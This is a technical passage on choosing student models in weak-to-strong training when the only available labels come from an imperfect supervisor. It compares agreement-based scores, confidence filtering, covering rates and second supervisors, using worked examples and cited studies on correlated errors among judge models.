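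A class-by-class correction has worked fairly well for choosing models when its assumption holds. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested one in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*. In this kind of data, some positive examples have labels and everything else is unlabeled. Their score, proxy accuracy, requires the overall share of positives, π:

proxy accuracy = 2π × share of known positives marked positive + share of a representative sample marked negative

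The adjusted score's expected value is the student's accuracy plus a constant, π, so it ranks students correctly given enough data. On a version of CIFAR-10, the researchers used it to choose settings and checkpoints for 23 training methods and variants. Using it instead of correct validation labels lowered accuracy by a median of 1.2 points, and by at most 2.6 points for 22 of the 23. The other, Holistic-PU, fell from 81.8% to 50.2%. The known positives were a random sample of all positives, so the data met the assumption by design. A supervisor that recognizes only obvious positives would violate it.

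A developer with a few correct labels could also use them to estimate and remove the bias in each student's score. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a 2026 study of models that grade other models, cites a proof that when the judge is no more accurate than the models it grades, this correction can save at most half of the correct labels a developer would otherwise need. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor is usually no more accurate than the students it grades.

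### Aiming for the supervisor's own accuracy

A perfect student agrees with the supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right, so a developer might choose the student whose agreement rate is closest to the supervisor's accuracy. In the 1,000-question example, where the supervisor is right 70% of the time, this would select the perfect student. Without a perfect student, it would select the undertrained one, at 71% agreement, over the corrector, at 76%, even though the undertrained student is 15 points less accurate.

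On yes/no tasks, agreement equals the supervisor's accuracy whenever the number of supervisor mistakes the student copies equals the number of questions the student gets wrong that the supervisor got right. If the supervisor answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, a perfect student has 70% agreement because both numbers are zero. A student for which both numbers are 150 also has 70% agreement, but its accuracy is only 70%. If both are 300, agreement is still 70% and accuracy is 40%.

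The rule can work within a single run if the student masters the task before it learns the supervisor's mistakes. In the earlier example with three checkpoints, the rule would correctly choose the middle one, which has 68% agreement. But under the assumptions of Chen and colleagues' theorem, no student's expected agreement can exceed the supervisor's accuracy, so aiming for agreement equal to that accuracy is the same as maximizing agreement.

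Song, Kim and colleagues (2019) tested a similar rule on training labels in *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* If 30% of the labels are wrong, they stop training when the network disagrees with 30% of them. This rule would be ideal if the network learned every correct label before any wrong one. Networks don't learn in quite that order, so the rule did worse than choosing when to stop with a small set of correct validation labels. Networks also learned wrong labels sooner when all the mislabeled examples in a class had the same wrong label than when the errors were spread evenly across classes.

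### Minimum scores and tolerances

Another option is to use agreement only to reject students that score below some minimum. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student with at least 90% accuracy must agree with it on at least 60% of yes/no questions, so a 60% minimum would reject such a student only through sampling error. But all four students in the 1,000-question example, including the imitator, would also pass. Raising the minimum to 70% would reject the earlier student with 95% accuracy and 68% agreement. A minimum can reject a student that failed to learn the task, but the developer still needs other evidence to choose among those that pass.

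To decide when to stop training, a developer could take the earliest checkpoint whose agreement is within a set tolerance of the best. This assumes that the student learns the task first and that the last gains in agreement come mostly from copying. In the gradient-flow example, where the score is misfit, a tolerance of 0.05 would select the checkpoint at time 10 in the table. Its error is 0.100, compared with 0.250 if training continues indefinitely.

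The right tolerance depends on how much agreement the student gains by copying, which the developer doesn't know. In the example with three checkpoints, a tolerance below 17 points misses the accurate middle checkpoint, and a tolerance of 23 points selects the undertrained early one. If the student learns the supervisor's mistakes before it learns the task, stopping earlier only makes the student worse. A tolerance can also reduce accuracy when the supervisor's errors are random. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, a model with 2 points less agreement is 5 points less accurate.

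Sampling error isn't a good basis for setting the tolerance either, because it shrinks as labels are added and the imitation bias doesn't. Chen and colleagues' bound is 4.8 points for 1,000 held-out labels but only about 0.5 points for 100,000. With a tolerance that small, the rule is almost the same as picking the highest score.

### Scoring only the confident labels

If the supervisor reports a probability for each answer, the developer can limit the agreement score to questions where that probability is high. This removes many wrong labels if the supervisor is well calibrated, meaning answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The table shows the effect on the 1,000-question example, assuming each student retains the supervisor's correct answers and overrides its mistakes at the same rates as before.

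| Supervisor's accuracy on the questions kept | Imitator | Corrector | Undertrained | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (all questions) | 94.9% | 76.0% | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| 90% | 96.3% | 88.2% | 77.0% | 90.0% |
| 98% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 79.4% | 98.0% |

The perfect student moves from last to first as the filter gets stricter. But the corrector never overtakes the imitator. The imitator matches the supervisor more often both where the supervisor is right and where it is wrong, so it stays ahead whatever the mix of right and wrong cases.

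Filtering also removes most of the questions on which students could improve on the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor is 90% accurate on the 500 questions where it is confident and 50% accurate on the other 500. The filter removes 250 of its 300 mistakes and about five-sixths of the corrector's overrides. The score then mainly measures how well students do on questions the supervisor already tends to get right.

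If the supervisor is confidently wrong, its mistakes pass through the filter. For example, a supervisor that marks every long answer correct may be most confident about the longest ones. Song and colleagues found a similar weakness in a common way of cleaning training data, which treats the examples a network fits best as correctly labeled. This method separated correct labels from wrong ones well when the errors were random. But the two groups overlapped closely when the mislabeled examples in each class all had the same wrong label, and also on a real dataset of food photographs. This is only indirect evidence about the filter, because the method uses the network's fit instead of the supervisor's confidence.

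### Accepting more than one answer

On tasks with several possible answers, an uncertain supervisor could list every answer it considers plausible. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) describes scores for such data. The simplest is the covering rate, the share of held-out examples on which the student's answer is on the supervisor's list. This score does not penalize a correct override if the list includes the correct answer.

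Suppose the supervisor's first choice is right 70% of the time and its top two choices include the right answer 90% of the time. A perfect copy of the supervisor scores 100% on both ordinary agreement and the covering rate, while a student that is always right scores 70% on agreement and 90% on the covering rate. The method doesn't help on yes/no tasks, because a list of both answers would accept everything.

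The review gives a condition under which the covering rate ranks students correctly. The correct answer must always be on the list, and every wrong answer must have the same chance, g, of joining it. For a student with accuracy s:

expected covering rate = s + (1−s)·g

The review's other score, approximated accuracy, also uses the student's own probabilities. Suppose the list is "wolf" and "dog", and the student gives 60% to "wolf", 20% to "dog" and 20% to "fox". Its top answer is on the list, so it scores 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. This can estimate accuracy well if the student's probabilities are reliable, but an overconfident student scores close to 1 for any listed answer, right or wrong.

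Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested both scores in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*. They asked ten crowd workers to list possible labels for each CIFAR-10 photograph, then trained students on the lists with 26 methods. For a network called ResNet, the table shows how much accuracy was lost by choosing settings and checkpoints with each score instead of correct validation labels.

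| Lists used | Covering rate: average loss | Covering rate: largest loss | Approximated accuracy: average loss | Approximated accuracy: largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten workers' lists combined | 0.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 53.2 |
| The longest list from any one worker | 1.6 | 5.1 | 8.3 | 27.9 |

The covering rate did well even though the lists didn't meet the theorem's condition and the longest ones often left out the correct label. But these lists came from many people, whose individual habits may partly cancel out. A single supervisor model could leave out the correct answer in the same kind of case every time, and a student could learn that pattern.

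### Scoring with a second supervisor

All of these adjustments reuse the supervisor that labeled the training data. A developer could instead have a different supervisor label the held-out set. The student wasn't trained on the second supervisor's labels, but it may still share some of that supervisor's mistakes, either because the first supervisor made them too or because the student made them before training.

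On a yes/no task, a perfect copy of the training supervisor and a perfect student give different answers only where the training supervisor is wrong. On each of those questions, the second supervisor agrees with the perfect student if its answer is right and with the copy if its answer is wrong. The perfect student therefore scores higher exactly when the second supervisor repeats fewer than half of the training supervisor's mistakes. The second supervisor's overall accuracy doesn't affect this comparison.

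The next table applies this to the 1,000-question example. Both supervisors are right 70% of the time. The second supervisor's mistakes are unrelated to the students' answers, both among the questions the training supervisor gets right and among those it gets wrong.

| Share of the training supervisor's mistakes that the second supervisor repeats | Imitator | Corrector | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
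| 100% (the same supervisor) | 94.9% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| 70% | 79.2% | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| 50% | 68.8% | 67.7% | 70.0% |
| 30% (independent mistakes) | 58.4% | 64.4% | 70.0% |

The corrector overtakes the imitator once the overlap falls below about 47%. With independent mistakes, the ranking is completely correct.

Two language models may share too many mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine model judges, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected in the whole test if their errors were independent. If two supervisors are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors have this correlation, the second repeats about 57% of the first's mistakes, so a perfect copy would still beat a perfect student. At the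 same error rate, the correlation of the least correlated pair of judges, 0.16, would reduce the overlap to about 41%, and the perfect student would win. More accurate supervisors also overlap less. If each is wrong 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.39 gives an overlap of about 45%.

Adding more supervisors doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge, because the judges tended to err on the same comparisons. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends measuring how much the judges' mistakes overlap on answers the trained model can produce, instead of assuming that judges from different companies make independent mistakes. For choosing between two students, the relevant questions are those they answer differently, since only those can affect which student leads.

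A second supervisor can reveal that a ranking depends on the choice of supervisor. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), three different models came first on a chatbot benchmark depending on which of five judges scored them. Qwen tied for first under its own scoring but came last by consensus. If two supervisors rank different students first, the developer knows that at least one ranking is wrong, but not which. If they rank the same student first, they may both be rewarding a mistake they share. Kim and colleagues recommend using correct labels to calibrate the scores for each pair of model and judge, because the size of the bias depends on both.
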